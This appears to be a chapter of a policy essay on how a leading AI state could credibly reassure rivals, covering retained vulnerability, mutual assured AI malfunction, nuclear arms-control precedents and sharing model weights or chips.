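Iran put its Fordow enrichment plant where it would be hard to bomb. A state that wanted to reassure its rivals could instead leave a valuable programme, or its own cities, open to attack. This choice, called retained vulnerability, lets rivals keep the power to punish the state. It would keep its weapons and AI systems and give up only the protection.

### Why exposure keeps a penalty from fading

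In an earlier example, the penalty for breaking a promise shrank as the weaker state's chance of winning a war fell, until cheating became worthwhile. Now suppose the rising state leaves exposed something worth 1 unit, which the weaker state could destroy no matter how far behind it fell. The rising state can never gain more than 0.8 units by breaking its promise, so it always does better by keeping it.

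A shield with a 30 per cent chance of saving the exposed asset would reduce the expected loss to 0.7. If the weaker state's chance of winning a war is 0.1, the gain from cheating is also 0.7, so a slightly better shield would make cheating worthwhile.

Staying vulnerable has features of both kinds of commitment. A leader who ignored every penalty could still attack at once, so vulnerability works by changing incentives. But the state has also given up the ability to protect itself and would need time to get it back. If its rivals saw it building defenses, they could respond before those defenses were ready.

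The distinction between removing capability and changing incentives is even less clear if the exposed asset is something the state would need for an attack, such as a data centre. A rival that destroyed it would both punish the state and take away some of its capability, as a foreign host could with chips housed abroad.

### Cities as hostages

Schelling compared nuclear deterrence to the old practice of exchanging hostages. Americans and Soviets were in effect hostages in their own cities, because each government could destroy the other's people at any time. He concluded that weapons that can only kill civilians give their owner no reason to strike first, while weapons that can destroy the enemy's missiles do. Even a shield over cities can frighten a rival, because the protected side could then attack without fear of retaliation.

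Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking Out of the Security Dilemma*, argued, as Yoder later did, that a state usually has to accept some danger to reassure a rival, because the gestures it can safely make are too small to convince anyone. Montgomery allows that a state can sometimes avoid this when weapons for attack and defence are easy to tell apart, since it can then invest only in defence. This exception is little help with AI, because the same system can often serve both purposes.

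A leading AI state might still face an easier choice than the states Montgomery describes. Leaving its data centres exposed would risk a great deal of money and its technological lead, but probably not its survival.

### The ABM Treaty of 1972

The main precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Each promised not to build a nationwide defence against long-range missiles, but could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States finished a site in North Dakota in 1975, and Congress voted within weeks to close it.

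The two governments worried most about a shield combined with a surprise attack. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its enemy destroys 950 of them in a first strike. A shield that can stop 50 warheads would hardly matter against the full thousand, but it would stop all 50 that survived. In the earlier formula for when a first strike is worthwhile, such a shield has the same effect as a higher π, the chance of escaping retaliation.

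Soviet leaders did not accept this reasoning at first. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for limits on missile defences at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defence was moral and attack was not. The Soviet leadership changed its mind within five years, probably in part because it feared that the Americans would build better defences.

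The treaty also made a shield slow to rebuild. Factories could build interceptors fairly quickly, but the huge radars that guided them took years, so the treaty restricted where new radars could stand and which way they could face. It also banned interceptor systems based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers. Each side checked compliance with its own satellites rather than inspectors, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

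In 1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking objects in space, but admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty, and then dismantled it. The Americans took some years to notice the radar, but they found it before it was working.

### How the ban on shields ended

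Either country could leave the treaty on six months' notice if it decided that its supreme interests were in danger. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the United States had to defend itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states, and the treaty ended in June 2002. By then Russia's economy was about 3 per cent the size of America's at market exchange rates. The stronger side thus dropped its promise after the gap had widened, as the theory of commitment problems predicts, though its stated reason had nothing to do with Russia.

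President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In 2018 he unveiled several weapons designed to get past missile defences and presented them as a response to the withdrawal.

Americans remained vulnerable to Russia after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because their government could not build a good enough shield. Its 44 interceptors in Alaska and California might stop a few North Korean missiles, but Russia has well over a thousand warheads on long-range missiles. The treaty had let either side withdraw with six months' notice, so the difficulty of the engineering protected Russia more than the treaty did.

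That protection may not last. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a shield against attacks by major powers as well as smaller ones, whereas earlier governments had relied on the threat of retaliation to deter Russia and China. In May he announced a design called Golden Dome, which would put interceptors in orbit. He said it would cost $175 billion and be working by the end of his term. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that orbital interceptors able to stop only one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea could cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years. China and Russia jointly called the plan deeply destabilising. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

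### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) list an impenetrable missile shield among the inventions that AI might make possible. They want the major powers to keep their AI projects vulnerable, much as the ABM Treaty kept cities vulnerable.

They argue that no major power would wait quietly while a rival built a superintelligence. It would be in danger if the rival used the system against it, and also if the rival lost control of the system. It would therefore sabotage the project first, and since every government can foresee this, none can expect to finish. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state could sabotage a rival's project in steps of increasing severity:

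| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, or breaking into its employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at data centres or the plants that power them |
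| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think that this threat already exists but that governments need to keep it stable. They suggest several measures:

- Governments should tell each other what would provoke each step, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.
- Companies should build large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
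- Rivals should be able to inspect data centres, so that they can tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service.
- Governments should agree not to bury or fortify their data centres, since even a rumour of this could cause alarm.

Building data centres above ground is also much cheaper and faster. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, an underground site would take three to five times as long to build, and a project that relied on one could cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

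MIRI's draft agreement would have governments ban large training runs. Under MAIM, a leader could keep all its chips and go on developing AI, as long as its rivals did not think it was about to gain a decisive advantage.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, but a rival would sabotage an AI project before the project could produce a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to their critics. It matters for a leader whose rivals might be helpless once it had that advantage, because they could act while they still had the means. In the race modelled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the expected damage from a disaster does not restrain any state, because waiting does not make the disaster less likely. If a rival's data centres were exposed,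 a waiting state could sabotage them.

The proposal works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project, can damage it enough to set it back a long way, and are willing to do so. Critics have challenged all three assumptions.

### Whether rivals could see a dangerous project

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, April 2025) compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence and finds it weaker on nearly every point. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a leader could advance in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack.

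Hendrycks and colleagues propose a warning sign they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay in a series that does not speak for the whole institute, objects that this would be the last possible moment to act. Some people think such a process could move too fast for any response. Developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and they can keep improving a model after training, so foreign spies would find its abilities even harder to judge.

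Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. For example, American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how devastating it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold.

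This comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because a government that launches a cyberattack knows it is doing so, while an AI developer may not know when its system has become dangerous. The developer could cross a vague line by accident, or its rival could wrongly think it had.

Inspections would help with both problems. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting them. MIRI's essay points out that this reasoning is circular, because a rival has to see a violation before it can threaten to punish one. A leading state that wanted to be believed could get around this by inviting inspectors before anyone threatened it. The United States failed to do this when it gave up biological weapons.

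### What happened to data centres in the Gulf

In 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iran sent drones against large data centres in the Gulf that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS said that drones hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another landed close to one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to put out fires caused further damage. In April a second group of AWS facilities in Bahrain failed, which took the company's whole Bahrain region offline.

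More than six months after the first strikes, AWS had not repaired the damage. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes AWS's 15 September announcement that it could no longer recover data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. AWS gave no date for finishing repairs and said it would next report on Bahrain in early 2027. *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (The Wall Street Journal), also from September, counted more than 130 services still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain. AWS had restored five at each site.

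Iran's drone strikes on data centres are good evidence that a state can put a data centre out of action for a long time, since drones carry far smaller warheads than ballistic missiles. AI data centres are usually larger than the ones Iran hit, which makes them easier targets, and they cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt.

The AWS case is weaker evidence that attacks could stop an AI project. Most of AWS's customers had already moved to data centres in other regions, using backups where they had them. A developer with many sites could likewise move a training run if it had kept a copy. The Gulf sites are also within 200 miles of Iran, in a region still at war, so a company has good reason not to rush to replace expensive equipment there. A government that thought its survival depended on AI would probably rebuild faster.

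Cyberattacks might do less damage than drones. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI's essay. AI chips come in different makes and belong to different companies, so one worm would not reach them all, and operators could cut the power to stop it spreading. Developers could restart a spoiled training run from an earlier saved version. The essay also gives a first-hand account of exercises in which players acting as the American and Chinese governments sabotaged each other's projects. They slowed each other down but never stopped AI development. A few games are only slight evidence, but the result fits what happened in the Gulf.

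### How long an attack would delay a leader

By the earlier estimates, a state that lost all its chips but kept buying its usual share of new ones would recover in seven to nine months. The table shows recovery times for smaller losses, assuming the state's suppliers kept selling and it had buildings and electricity ready.

| Share of chips destroyed | Recovery if computing power doubles every 7 months | Recovery if it doubles every 9 months |
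|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 months | 5.3 months |
| 90% | 6.5 months | 8.3 months |

Actual recovery would take longer, because an attack would also destroy buildings and power connections. A rival could prevent recovery altogether by destroying the plants that make the chips, but most of the advanced plants are in Taiwan, so this would mean a much larger war.

The leader's government could also give all the chips that survived an attack to one developer. The United States has about 78 per cent of the world's AI computing power on the rough figures used earlier. If an attack destroyed four-fifths of it, the rest would still be about 16 per cent of the world's present total. The developer could then have more computing power than OpenAI had before the attack (about 11 per cent at the end of 2025), though the chips would be scattered over many small sites and harder to use for training.

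MIRI's essay concludes that sabotage would only delay a determined state. A delay matters less when the state's lead is longer. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month delay to the United States could let China catch up. If the lead were three years, the same delay would hardly change the balance. Exposed data centres therefore do not fully solve the problem of fading penalties. A rival may always be able to destroy them, but it gains less by doing so as it falls further behind, unless it can attack again each time the leader rebuilds.

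Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state might keep racing despite the threat. They argue that the threat would still be useful because the state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it refused to negotiate and kept fortifying its sites, its rivals would know what it intended.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A state that attacked American data centres would risk nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Governments also treat training AI as normal business and firing missiles at data centres as an outrage, so the American government might dismiss a threat to attack them as a bluff.

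History gives mixed evidence on whether states will use force to stop a rival's technology. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, but China tested its first bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That action shows that states sometimes do use force, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The bombing also left inspectors unable to say where Iran's enriched uranium was, and attacks on an AI project might likewise make it harder to monitor.

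Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will find the lower steps much easier to take. Spies and cyber units need little justification to prepare attacks on a rival's technology, and covert sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. As officials come to understand the stakes, Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to increasingly see a bid for superintelligence as itself an act of war.

Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues raised a different difficulty. Abandoning an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as having a rival destroy it, so the state may as well carry on and hope to escape attack. Suppose, for illustration, that success would be worth 10 to the leader, and that it would lose the 1 it had spent if an attack succeeded. The leader would give up only if the chance of a successful attack were above 91 per cent. If its rival also threatened other assets worth 9,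 a chance above 50 per cent would be enough. For this reason, MIRI's essay predicts that rivals will end up threatening much more than data centres, which would be more dangerous for everyone.

These objections are strongest against the claim that MAIM would hold back a state bent on dominance. A leader that stays exposed to reassure its rivals has a different aim. To wait safely, China would mainly need to know that it could stop an American project later. It would matter less if Americans suspected China was bluffing, because China knows its own resolve better than they do. But China would still have to trust that its weapons would work and that the targets would stay exposed.

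### Thieves and third parties

A state cannot easily leave itself open to one rival alone. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect model weights from terrorists and criminals, while rival governments keep the ability to break in and sabotage their projects. Poor security would let in all of them. Many of the tools intelligence services use also reach criminals eventually, and a thief who copied the weights could use them to harm countries that had no part in the bargain.

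Physical exposure is more selective, because a site's location affects who can attack it. Developers could guard their weights closely and still leave their buildings and power lines above ground. Few countries have missiles that can reach the middle of North America, so a remote site there would be open to attack by Russia and China but not by most others. In the Gulf, Iran needed only drones, and if the host country had several hostile neighbours, all of them would have a chance to attack.

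Even a few rivals increase the danger of mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can expect an attack if any one of its rivals finds its project too risky. The most nervous government would in effect set the limit for everyone. If each of five rivals had a 5 per cent chance each year of attacking because of a false alarm, the yearly chance of at least one attack would be about 23 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might prefer an early war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best systems.

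A shared off switch might let a few chosen governments stop a project without leaving it vulnerable to everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest one as a later stage of MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a worldwide version and lists questions its designers would have to answer, including who would control the switch, how to avoid harmful false alarms, and how to stop hackers or an AI system from using it.

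### How a leader could end its exposure

A leader that accepted exposure could later fortify, hide or disperse its data centres. Burying them would give rivals the clearest warning. If an ordinary site took a year to build, an underground one would take three to five years, on the estimate given earlier. Rivals that needed 15 months to notice and respond could do so well before it was finished.

Other ways for the leader to become less vulnerable are faster and harder to see. Developers could fix the security flaws that foreign spies relied on, perhaps within weeks. They could also spread training across many small sites if methods for training over slow connections improved. The leader might break its word without intending to, because good security against criminals would close the same gaps. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage,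 deterrence would depend entirely on threats to fire missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. A rival that saw it was losing its other options would also have reason to strike early.

Attacks by third parties also push states to fortify. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported in September 2026 that the Emirates would probably split up a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. According to Reuters' unnamed sources, officials were also considering underground sites, air defences and buildings inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned. The measures make sense against Iranian drones, but they would also make the site harder for China to attack. If the United States did the same at home, Beijing could not easily tell whether Washington was protecting itself from Iran or preparing to break its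 promise.

A leading state could also end its exposure to attack without building anything, by announcing that it would answer any attack on its data centres with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney describe such a strategy, in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation, fortify its projects and hide its progress. They call it risky but think the United States may not want to give up the chance of a decisive victory. A government could make that threat in an afternoon, and its rivals would see no construction to warn them. They could still attack if they believed the threat was a bluff.

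## What can and cannot be made irreversible

A leading state that leaves its data centres open to attack can reverse that decision, and so can its next government. Rivals would be better protected if the state took a step that later governments could undo only so slowly and visibly that others had time to respond. Arms-control specialists call such a step irreversible, although a determined state can usually find some way to undo it.

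An irreversible step is credible because it also constrains later leaders with other aims. Donald Trump was able to undo the American side of the Iran deal within six months, but an Iranian leader who wanted plutonium from the Arak reactor would first have had to repair or replace the reactor vessel, which had been filled with concrete under the deal.

Changes of government make promises hard to trust, but they can help a rival when a lost capability takes a long time to rebuild. Suppose each new government has a one in five chance of wanting the capability back, and rebuilding it takes two full terms. If the governments' aims are independent, the chance that two in a row will want it is only one in 25. In practice a second government often shares the first's aims, so the real chance would be higher, but the project could still collapse halfway.

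### How hard a step is to undo

Irreversibility became a formal aim of nuclear diplomacy in the 1990s. In 1994 the United States and Russia set up a working group to make sure material from dismantled warheads was not used in new ones. In 2000 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, adopted 13 practical steps towards disarmament. The fifth was that a "principle of irreversibility" should apply to nuclear disarmament and related cuts in weapons.

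*The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) reports that governments have never agreed on what the principle of irreversibility means. Most specialists now treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) distinguishes "total" irreversibility, which no state can guarantee, from "adequate" irreversibility, which makes rearming hard enough for the purpose.

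*The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Muti, Christopher and Stott, 2023) measures the difficulty of reversing disarmament by the time and resources a state would need to rebuild, and by its risk of discovery. The same step can be hard to reverse by one measure and easy by the other. A state that puts its weapons uranium in a storeroom under inspectors' seals could take it back in a day with almost no resources, but the inspectors would soon know. If it dismantled a secret factory that nobody had inspected, rebuilding might take years, and other countries might see none of the work.

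Combining several steps makes reversal harder. Muti and colleagues give the example of a state that stores its uranium under seal, dismantles its centrifuges and removes the plants that turn uranium into metal. It could reverse any one of these steps fairly easily, but to make a bomb it might have to reverse all three. If inspectors had an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting each reversal, they would have about an 88 per cent chance of detecting at least one.

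Visibility can also lapse while the physical change lasts. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of weapons in three years. Inspections ended ten years later. Mayhew and colleagues argue that their absence allowed suspicions of cheating to grow, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Nobody could rebuild the destroyed missiles, but both countries now plan to deploy new ones.

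States also disagree about how hard a change must be to reverse. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States could convert nuclear bombers to carry only conventional weapons. Russia worried that the United States could convert them back, although this would take time and effort. Both sides carried out the treaty despite the dispute.

Governments usually insist on a way to leave the agreements they sign. Nearly all nuclear arms treaties let a member withdraw if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests (Rodgers and Williams 2023, *The Irreversibility Paradox*). Rodgers and Williams compared six agreements and found that the more flexible ones lasted longer. A worried rival might therefore do better to ask for physical changes that outlast a withdrawal than for a treaty that forbids withdrawal.

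### Weapons uranium that became reactor fuel

In February 1993 Russia agreed to turn 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into fuel for American power stations. That was enough for about 20,000 warheads, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013). Russian plants mixed it with much less enriched uranium, which cut the share of uranium-235 from around 90 per cent to below 5. The first shipment crossed the Atlantic in 1995, and the last reached Baltimore on 10 December 2013.

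The American company USEC bought more than 14,000 tonnes of the resulting fuel in a programme worth $8 billion, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013). The fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity. Both governments monitored the work with methods that did not reveal Russia's warhead designs.

Diluting the uranium would not have been a strong barrier by itself. Raising natural uranium to reactor grade takes roughly three-quarters of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade, so a state that kept the diluted uranium would have a long head start. Russia could not recover the material because it had gone to another country, where reactors consumed it.

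Russia could still replace all 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, but making it from natural uranium would take about 97,000 tonnes, more than the world's mines produce in a year. If Russia's enrichment plants can perform about 27 million separative work units a year (the industry's measure of enrichment), the work would occupy all of them for nearly four years. Other governments would almost certainly notice, because Russia would have to stop selling fuel to foreign power stations.

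The programme survived 20 years of changing relations, including the war in Kosovo in 1999 and Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. Russia earned money from each delivery, so it never had to rely on American goodwill for its reward. But the programme did not limit Russia's forces, because Russia kept far more weapons uranium than its remaining warheads needed. Like Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, the programme is weak evidence that a state would give up something its power depended on.

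### Weapons plutonium that did not go away

In 2000 the United States and Russia signed a similar agreement, under which each would dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium. Plutonium is harder to dispose of than uranium. Weapons uranium can be diluted with a weaker grade of uranium, and chemistry cannot separate the two because they are the same element, so a state would have to enrich the mixture again to use it in weapons. Nearly any mixture of plutonium isotopes can make a bomb, so the only simple way to dilute plutonium is with a different substance, which chemists can remove.

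The 2010 version of the agreement dealt with this by sending the plutonium through reactors. Each country would turn its share into mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium and uranium. A reactor would consume some of the plutonium, change the isotopes in the rest and leave it inside intensely radioactive waste. The standard, which the US National Academy of Sciences had proposed in 1994, was that recovering the plutonium should be about as hard as extracting it from the used fuel of ordinary power stations.

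The United States began building a fuel plant in South Carolina, but the cost rose by billions of dollars. In 2016 the Obama administration proposed to abandon the plant, dilute the plutonium and bury it in a deep salt mine in New Mexico. Russian President Vladimir Putin objected that the United States could dig the plutonium up and use it in weapons again.

He was right about the chemistry. The United States answered that reopening the mine would be slow and conspicuous, and that a country wanting more warheads would first use the plutonium it had kept for its arsenal. Burial therefore made recovery easy to detect but did less to make it slow and expensive. But the agreement required both countries to approve any new method, and Russia had not approved this one.

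Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016, complaining of "unfriendly actions". Its conditions for returning went well beyond plutonium and included an end to American sanctions and fewer American troops in eastern Europe. On 27 October 2025 Putin signed a law that ended Russia's participation. Trump had already ordered an end to most of the American dilution programme in May 2025, so that companies could use the plutonium as reactor fuel.

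*Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), by IPFM, an international group of experts on weapons materials, reports that Russia's president signed a law ratifying the agreement in 2011 but the government never officially published it, so in IPFM's view the agreement was never in force. The report also notes that Putin's 2016 decree suspending the agreement barred Russia from using the 34 tonnes of plutonium for any military purpose. The new withdrawal law does not mention this ban, so the ban appears to stand until a president revokes it.

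| | Weapons uranium | Weapons plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 500 tonnes, all Russian | 34 tonnes from each country |
| Agreement | 1993 | Signed in 2000, amended in 2010 |
| Method | Mix with weaker uranium, then burn in American reactors | Burn in reactors; the United States later preferred dilution and burial |
| Money | Russia earned billions from the sales | Disposal cost far more than the fuel was worth |
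| Outcome | Finished in December 2013 | Russia suspended it in 2016 and left in 2025 |
| What would stop Russia from using the material in weapons | The material is gone | A presidential decree |

A state can go back on a promise to take an irreversible step until it has taken that step. The uranium programme worked one shipment at a time, so if Russia had stopped halfway, the United States would still have had the first 250 tonnes. The plutonium agreement left most of the irreversible work to the end of a long and expensive building project, and the two governments fell out before reaching that stage.

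### Whether people can forget how to build a weapon

Scrapping weapons and materials does not remove the knowledge of how to make them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that this knowledge may also fade. Designers rely on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. If nobody designed nuclear weapons for a generation, no one would be left to pass on this knowledge, and later designers would have to reinvent the parts they could not copy from documents.

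The physicists of the wartime Manhattan Project expected producing the uranium and plutonium to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the weapon would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but they did not test their copy until 1949, four years after the original.

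Ritchie gives the more recent example of American nuclear testing. The United States last exploded a nuclear device in 1992. The following year, President Bill Clinton told the government to stay ready to resume testing within two to three years. Officials kept staff at the Nevada site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired experts. Even so, a 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline, because the teams had dispersed and most of the equipment was no longer used. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, said that testing would "have to be reinvented, not simply resumed".

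This is good evidence that unused skills decay, since they did so even while the government was paying to keep them. But American laboratories still understand their existing warheads well, partly because they have spent heavily on simulations and smaller experiments. The Soviet example also suggests that people may need only a few years, not decades, to reinvent something once they know it can be done.

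AI knowledge would probably fade more slowly. Training a very large model takes tacit skill, such as recognising early that a run is going wrong. But thousands of people have this skill, many methods exist as code that anyone can copy exactly, and researchers would keep practising on small models even under a strict ban on large ones. An AI system that can do research also stores some of the know-how, which would remain available after human experts retire.

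How hard a capability is to rebuild also depends on the surrounding industry. American nuclear testing became harder to restart because nobody else was buying the equipment or training the specialists. In Gan's model of an AI pause, secret work becomes easier every year because the supply of computing power keeps growing. A leading state that dismissed its AI researchers could expect their knowledge to fade only if most of the world also stopped AI research.

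### Destroying one's own capability or giving it to others

If a leading AI state destroyed its own chips or model weights, it could later replace them, perhaps within seven to nine months in the case of chips. If it instead gave capability to others by publishing weights, sharing its methods or transferring chips, it mostly could not take that capability back. No government can delete every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a rival's engineers cannot unlearn a method.

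A gift reassures a rival by making it stronger, so it can resist or punish the leader later. Destruction instead weakens the leader, and the rival has to watch for rebuilding. In the worked example, the rising state gains 0.7 by breaking its promise if its rival has a one in ten chance of winning a war. If a gift raised that chance to one in three, the gain would fall to zero, and a later government of the rising state could not reverse this by changing its policy at home.

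Proving that the leader has no hidden data centre is very hard, but a rival that has been given a model's weights can run the model and measure what it can do. The rival still cannot tell whether the leader has kept a better model for itself.

A promise to share technology is no more believable than any other promise. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, so that an American shield would not frighten it. At the Reykjavik summit of 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously when the United States would not even share oil equipment or dairy machinery. The technology did not yet exist, so Reagan could only promise to share it later, when the United States would have had the least reason to do so. Sharing works as a commitment only if the leading state does it before gaining the advantage that frightens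 its rivals.

### How quickly a gift stops making rivals equal

A model remains available once its weights are published, but it soon falls behind newer ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models with published weights trailed the best of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that the best Chinese models, most of which had published weights, had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Both estimates come from benchmark tests, which may overstate a model's ability in real work if its developers trained it with those tests in mind.

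Suppose a rival's own models are always seven months behind the leader's. If the leader publishes its best model today, the rival catches up immediately. But the leader keeps improving, and in seven months the rival will have independently built a model as good as the published one. The published model then no longer helps the rival, and the gap is back to seven months. A single publication therefore narrows the gap only for a period equal to the leader's original lead.

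The leader would have to publish repeatedly to keep the gap small. The table shows the results if the rival cannot use the published models to speed up its own research.

| The leader publishes its best model | Largest gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7 months | 7 months |
| Every 12 months | 7 months | About 5 months |
| Every 6 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Every 3 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

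Regular publication is a promise about the future, so a new government could stop it. Rivals would have some protection, because they would notice a missed publication while the gap was still small. With publication every three months, the gap would be three months when the next model failed to appear, and it would take another four months to reach seven. But if AI systems had begun to improve themselves rapidly, four months might be too little warning.

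Equally capable models do not give two countries equal power, because the country with more chips can run more copies and use them to pull ahead again.

Sharing methods might have a longer effect, because a rival could build on them. By the estimate given earlier, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given model threefold each year. A rival with methods a year out of date and a seventh of the leader's chips would be at an effective disadvantage of 21 to one. Receiving the latest methods would reduce that to seven to one. The rival's researchers would also know better where to look next, and that knowledge would outlast any one model.

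Transferring chips would deal with the remaining gap. A leader with a seven-to-one advantage could reduce it to two to one by giving its rival about 24 per cent of its chips. If both countries then kept their usual shares of new purchases and total computing power doubled every seven months, the advantage would return to 3.4 to one after seven months and 4.6 to one after 14. The leader could not easily get the chips back, but it could soon regain much of its advantage by buying more. To prevent this, it would have to keep transferring chips or limit its own purchases, and a later government could end either arrangement.

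Whether the chips are irrecoverable also depends on their design. If they need regular software updates or licences from the leader, its government could disable them remotely. A rival would want chips that work without the leader's permission. It would also need to repair them, since hardware fails after some years of heavy use.

Diffusion, the spread of capability to others, is a firmer commitment than destroying one's own chips in that the leader cannot take back what it has already given. It is a weaker commitment about the future, because AI changes so quickly that the leader has to keep giving. Diffusion would therefore work best alongside a limit on the leader's own progress. If the frontier moved half as fast, a published model would stay useful for twice as long, and if the frontier stopped, the model would keep the rival level with the leader indefinitely.

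### The price in misuse

Publishing weights gives them to everyone, including criminals, terrorists and governments that have made no commitments, and any of them could remove the model's refusals. If researchers later find that the model can help people make a biological weapon, its developer can improve the next version but cannot withdraw the one already released. This permanence would reassure a rival, but it also means that mistakes cannot be corrected. The state may also later wish it had kept the advantage it gave away for its own defence.

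The more a published model would reassure rivals, the more dangerous it tends to be to publish. A model that can only write letters would be safe to publish but would not reassure a rival. A model that could help a weak state defend itself against a strong one would probably also help a small group attack a city's hospitals or power supply. The case for publishing models as a commitment is therefore weakest when the leader is closest to a decisive advantage, which is when its rivals most need a commitment they can believe.

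A leader could reduce the danger by giving the weights only to its main rival. Beijing and Washington both have strong reasons to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. But the rival might use the model against its neighbours, and thieves would have another place to steal it from. Other countries, which would receive nothing, might also fear that the two powers would dominate the world together.

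Aarne and Petrie propose special chips that could let a rival run a model without copying its weights. This would reduce theft and misuse, but the leader might be able to switch the model off, and any safeguard that lets the leader recall a model gives the rival a reason to doubt the gift. Giving the rival control of the switch would make the gift permanent again but remove the leader's power to prevent misuse.

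Sharing defences may be a better bargain. If the leader's AI found serious flaws in the software that runs a rival's power grid or military networks, the leader could disclose them for the rival to fix. The leader could not secretly restore a flaw once the rival had fixed it, so it would permanently lose that way of attacking. The rival's own engineers could write the repair, so the rival would not need to accept one from the leader that might contain a hidden weakness.

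The leader would have to disclose flaws privately at first, since publishing them would help criminals attack anyone who had not yet fixed them. The rival also could not know how many other flaws the leader was keeping secret. Disclosures would have to continue as software changed, and they would not address missile defences or other new weapons. But they would strengthen a rival's protection without giving every criminal a powerful AI model.

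## The case against irreversible restraint

A leader that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them if they turn out to help terrorists. Critics of irreversible restraint can make a similar complaint about any limit that a state cannot lift. Their argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can predict with much confidence how AI will develop or which country will lead.
2. A limit that suits today's AI may therefore turn out to be a mistake.
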